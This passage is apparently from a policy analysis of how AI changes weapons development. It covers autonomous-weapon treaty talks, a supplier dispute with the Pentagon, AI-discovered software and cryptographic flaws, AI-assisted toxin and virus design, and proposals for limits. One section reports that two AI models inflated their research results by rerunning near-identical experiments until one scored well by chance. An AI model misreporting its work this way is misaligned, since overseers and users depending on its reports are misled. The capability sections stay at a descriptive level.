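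The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what 98 supporters want. The conference ended on 20 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Instead, an expert group will keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be binding, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site. China has said it supports a ban, but it has defined the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For instance, it has defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they start.

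Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban than blinding lasers because armies have more use for them. They are also hard to recognise, because the AI modules that CSIS describes are small chips, sometimes with a camera, that fit into ordinary drones. An inspector could not easily tell a piloted drone from an autonomous one, and a software update might turn one into the other. This is an extreme form of the problem Vaynman and Volpe identified. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would match current Ukrainian practice, as CSIS reports it. But a person can't approve an attack once the enemy has jammed the link to the drone, so each side would be tempted to break the rule where jamming was heaviest.

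### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also try to limit how states use their technology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It did not want the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier impose the restriction. Anthropic said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it did not rule out such weapons permanently.

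The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and its competitor OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the military. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

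The dispute shows that a government may treat a supplier's limits as a threat even when it says it has no plans to cross them. It does not show that the Pentagon was about to build the weapons Anthropic objected to. Ukraine has also tried to depend less on its suppliers. Chinese export controls had already encouraged it to make more drone parts at home when American restrictions on satellite services exposed its reliance on US technology in October 2026, Euronews reported.

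A supplier's power to slow a weapons programme depends largely on whether the buyer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon could choose from several AI companies besides Anthropic. Ukraine still depends almost entirely on China for some motors, magnets and processors, so China has much more power to slow Ukraine's drone programme than Anthropic had to slow the Pentagon's.

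## Does AI make new weapons easier to discover?

The AI in a Ukrainian drone helps to steer an existing weapon. Researchers can also use AI to look for new weapons, which may not contain AI themselves. Its use in research could matter more for successor weapons, because the same model can help with a software attack, a poison or a bomb.

A research tool can also set off a search that no rival has provoked. As a rough rule, looking for a weapon is worthwhile for a state if

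p × V > C

where p is the chance that the search succeeds, V is what the weapon is worth to the state, and C is the cost of looking. A rival's breakthrough mainly raises V, while AI raises p or lowers C. Suppose a weapon would be worth $10 billion and a search has a 1 percent chance of finding it. The state can then justify spending up to $100 million. It would not pay for a search costing $300 million, but it would if AI cut the cost to $50 million, even if its rivals had done nothing.

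AI helps people invent things faster without making one invention lead to another. If several new weapons appeared at about the same time, AI could be their common cause, even if none of them led to the others. Rivalry could still contribute indirectly, because states that fear each other may fund better AI.

### Hacking tools

The best evidence comes from computer security, where researchers can often test an attack in minutes. An attacker usually needs a flaw in the target's software and an exploit, a way to use that flaw to crash or take control of the machine.

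In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If so, a powerful hacking tool came out of civilian research, much as nerve agents came out of research on insecticides.

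Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptional, so outside tests matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly measuring how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

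It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder. Epoch AI could not rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

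AI's hacking ability has improved quickly even without Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 the institute had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth each year. The newest models then exceeded that trend too.

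### Repairs and attacks

A defender who learns of a software flaw can repair it, and exploits for it then stop working on every machine that installs the repair. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that large organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Each disclosure gives defenders a chance to remove a potential weapon, but attackers also learn where to look.

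The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders are faster. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit and a hospital needs 20 days to install the repair, so the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 18 days, even though it still installs the repair in 20.

The evidence on actual harm is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with added safeguards. Polls that month and in September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. But *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI in 2026 up to 17 November, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out part of the attack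 in 79 of the 2026 cases and 13 of the 2025 cases.

These findings are compatible, because a poll of ordinary adults could easily miss a few hundred attacks on companies and governments. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators paying more attention to AI. Skilled people also still matter. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users of Mythos and a rival OpenAI model said they had to direct the models and check the results.

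Hacking tools release no energy and have killed few people, so they count as successor weapons mainly because so few people are needed to carry out an attack. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals or power grid could rank much higher on other measures, but AI has not yet produced one.

### Breaking a code

AI can also find faults in the mathematics behind computer security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Mythos Preview found a better way to attack HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, meant to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher involved was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

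HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Other mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another showed how to make it work.

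For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take about 585 years to do 2⁶⁴ steps and under five minutes to do 2³⁸. Attacks on the bigger versions remained impractical. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. They withdrew it from the US government's competition for new standards (Wetmore 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

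Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery protected future users and gave attackers nothing to break into. The same ability would be dangerous if a spy agency used it on a code already in use and kept the result secret. The model's other main result was an attack up to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but the full cipher remains secure.

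### Poisons and germs

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment in which they used their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be deadlier. Gerhard Schrader found his nerve agents by accident, whereas this search was deliberate and cost very little. But the researchers made none of the molecules, and a prediction of toxicity does not show that anyone could manufacture, store or spread the substance. VX is already so poisonous that a somewhat deadlier molecule might add little to what an army could already do.

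Most safety tests in biology measure whether AI helps beginners do what experts already know how to do. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July. In December the AI Security Institute reported that the best models gave better advice on laboratory problems than PhD-level experts did.

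Good advice from AI does not always make people better at laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a new trial might well have a different result.

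Helping beginners mainly spreads existing weapons, although it also makes them worse by reducing the number of people needed. Designing new organisms is closer to discovering new weapons. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect people from the model's training data. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus, but that people still have to test the designs in a laboratory to find out which ones work.

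### AI at the nuclear laboratories

Early in 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers at Livermore and Sandia could also use. The announced uses included basic science, computer security, and work to secure nuclear materials and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The three laboratories also say they use AI to speed up simulations, search for new materials and improve manufacturing.

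In a published example from fusion research, scientists combined simulations, earlier results and machine learning to predict the outcome of a laser experiment at Livermore in December 2022. They estimated beforehand that there was about a 74 percent chance that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered, and it did. Weapons scientists need the same kind of prediction because they can no longer test their bombs.

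AI could therefore weaken the test ban's restraint on new designs. Designers who trusted their predictions more might move further from the bombs they had tested. But a machine-learning program is least reliable when a new case differs greatly from its data, which is when a designer would most want a test. AI might also increase the advantage the United States already gets from its test records.

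The laboratories would probably not announce a new kind of weapon, so their public statements are weak evidence about secret work. There is also little sign that a shortage of design ideas is holding them back. American officials gave up on giant bombs because they could not name targets for them, a problem that easier calculations would not solve.

### The slow parts of weapons research

AI shortens a project only to the extent that the project consists of work AI can do. Let s be the share of the time that goes into such work, and a the factor by which AI speeds it up. A project that used to take T years then takes

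T × (1 − s + s/a)

The table applies this to three imaginary ten-year projects.

| Share of the work that AI can speed up | Time if AI does it ten times as fast | Time if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 40 percent | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 10 percent | 9.1 years | 9 years |

A software attack is probably close to the top row. A new nuclear weapon is much closer to the bottom if its makers still have to produce plutonium, build factories and check that the weapon works. Biological weapons are in between and may move up as laboratories automate more of their work.

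Checking an idea can take longer than finding it, even when all the work happens on a computer. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find its attack on the weakened cipher, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could simply run it, which nobody can do with a new bomb or disease.

AI also still has trouble with some kinds of open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two leading models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better method of training AI. The test compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, while Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

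Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical experiments until one scored well by chance. A weapons programme that relied on such reports could waste years on a design that didn't work. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still failed to match it, so they also struggled to carry out a known idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and points out that most benchmarks use tasks where success is easy to verify.

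These limits may not last. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI was quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure. Inventing a training method is also only one kind of research, and AI has already solved famous problems in mathematics. AI may pass such a test within a year or two, but new weapons would still require materials, factories and physical tests.

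### A century of weapons in a decade

Some researchers expect AI to bring many new weapons within a few years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

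Their argument starts from the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold. Together these trends would allow the number of AI researchers of a given ability to grow by a factor of

2.5 × 10 = 25

each year. While AI does only a small part of the world's research this growth hardly matters, but once AI does as much as people do, it would dominate the total.

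Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries run out. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Even in their cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold each year after AI catches up with people, or about ten million times over a decade. They expect AI to catch up within two decades, and possibly much sooner.

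They have in mind new weapons such as engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones, and machines that could build almost any structure atom by atom. They also expect robots to expand industry so fast that a state could build far more nuclear warheads than any has today. Nuclear warheads are an existing weapon, but an arsenal many times larger would be more destructive.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the need for experiments and equipment would slow progress. They reply that AI could plan much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and eventually operate robots. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if some fields hardly moved. This last point supports their general case more than their case about weapons, because a century of progress in mathematics would not produce a weapon that depends on slow manufacturing or a long series of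 tests. Their prediction is therefore most plausible for software, and for biology if simulations become reliable enough.

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, gave a Senate committee a narrower version of the warning in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back. It might also teach non-experts how to make dangerous weapons, although he noted that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

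He also told the committee that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. History supports him, since armies typically needed decades to adopt a new weapon and learn to use it. Software is a partial exception because an attacker can copy it immediately and use it without re-equipping an army. But even a highly effective cyberattack may not disarm a state whose nuclear forces can operate without the networks the attack destroys.

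Defenders would have the same research tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures against disease, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stocks of protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks. Still, they expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise for many years, partly because people and institutions would not speed up as much as research. Negotiators took almost five years to negotiate the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. If weapons arrived ten times as fast, a similar treaty would have to be ready in under six months.

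### Cancelling a rival's lead

A state that fell behind in AI might look for a weapon that made its rival's lead less useful, as Russia did when it developed Avangard and Poseidon in response to American missile defences. It could try to sabotage data centres, attack the satellites and networks that AI-enabled forces need, or enlarge its nuclear arsenal so that some of it would survive any surprise attack. One state's use of AI for research could therefore lead other states to develop new weapons, even if the AI had not yet produced a weapon itself.

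Koubi's model suggests that a rival's reason to develop a weapon against the leader's AI depends on how long the rival expects to stay behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the best open-weight AI model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. If a state can have nearly the same tool half a year later, it has little reason to spend ten years on a special weapon against it. It has much more reason if it believes that the leader's AI will soon improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up.

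*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that if states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they have a strong motive to race, whether or not they are right. Belief in the imaginary missile gap had a similar effect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025) discusses whether the ambiguous period before AGI arrives might be the most dangerous, since states would have to guess how close their rivals were.

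There is no public case yet of a state developing a weapon specifically to cancel a rival's lead in AI research. But in a spoken summary of the Senate testimony, Mitre called it "critical" for the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" made with AI, which would help it prepare for a surprise. A rival that heard this advice could reasonably conclude that it should start looking too.

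### Proposals for limits

AI companies have so far relied mainly on controlling who can use their most dangerous models. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the original Mythos arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. It has also worked with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, on a program that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology.

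Such restrictions delay the spread of an ability, but perhaps not for long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can keep these abilities from hostile users. If openly available models stay about half a year behind, a restriction gives defenders about six months to repair their software.

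On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also told a parliamentary committee that attackers seemed to have used AI against Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Britain wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI does, for incident reports and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

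Human control would not by itself stop AI from helping to discover weapons, because a scientist in full control of a model could ask it to design one. Independent checks could do more if they tested models for that ability before companies released them. Governments would also have to decide whether the same rules should apply to their own weapons laboratories, and states that value secret research would be reluctant to let outsiders inspect it.

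Frelinger and Mueller propose making AI companies and their infrastructure more resilient, so that a state would have less to fear from an attack or a rival's sudden advance. They draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Resilience would act as insurance, as a large missile force once did against improvements in enemy weapons, and it would not require rivals to trust each other.

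Governments can also control the physical steps that AI cannot skip. Inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium in most countries, and many companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. These controls work the same way whether a person or an AI model thought of the weapon. An attack made entirely of software needs no special material, so similar controls cannot stop it.
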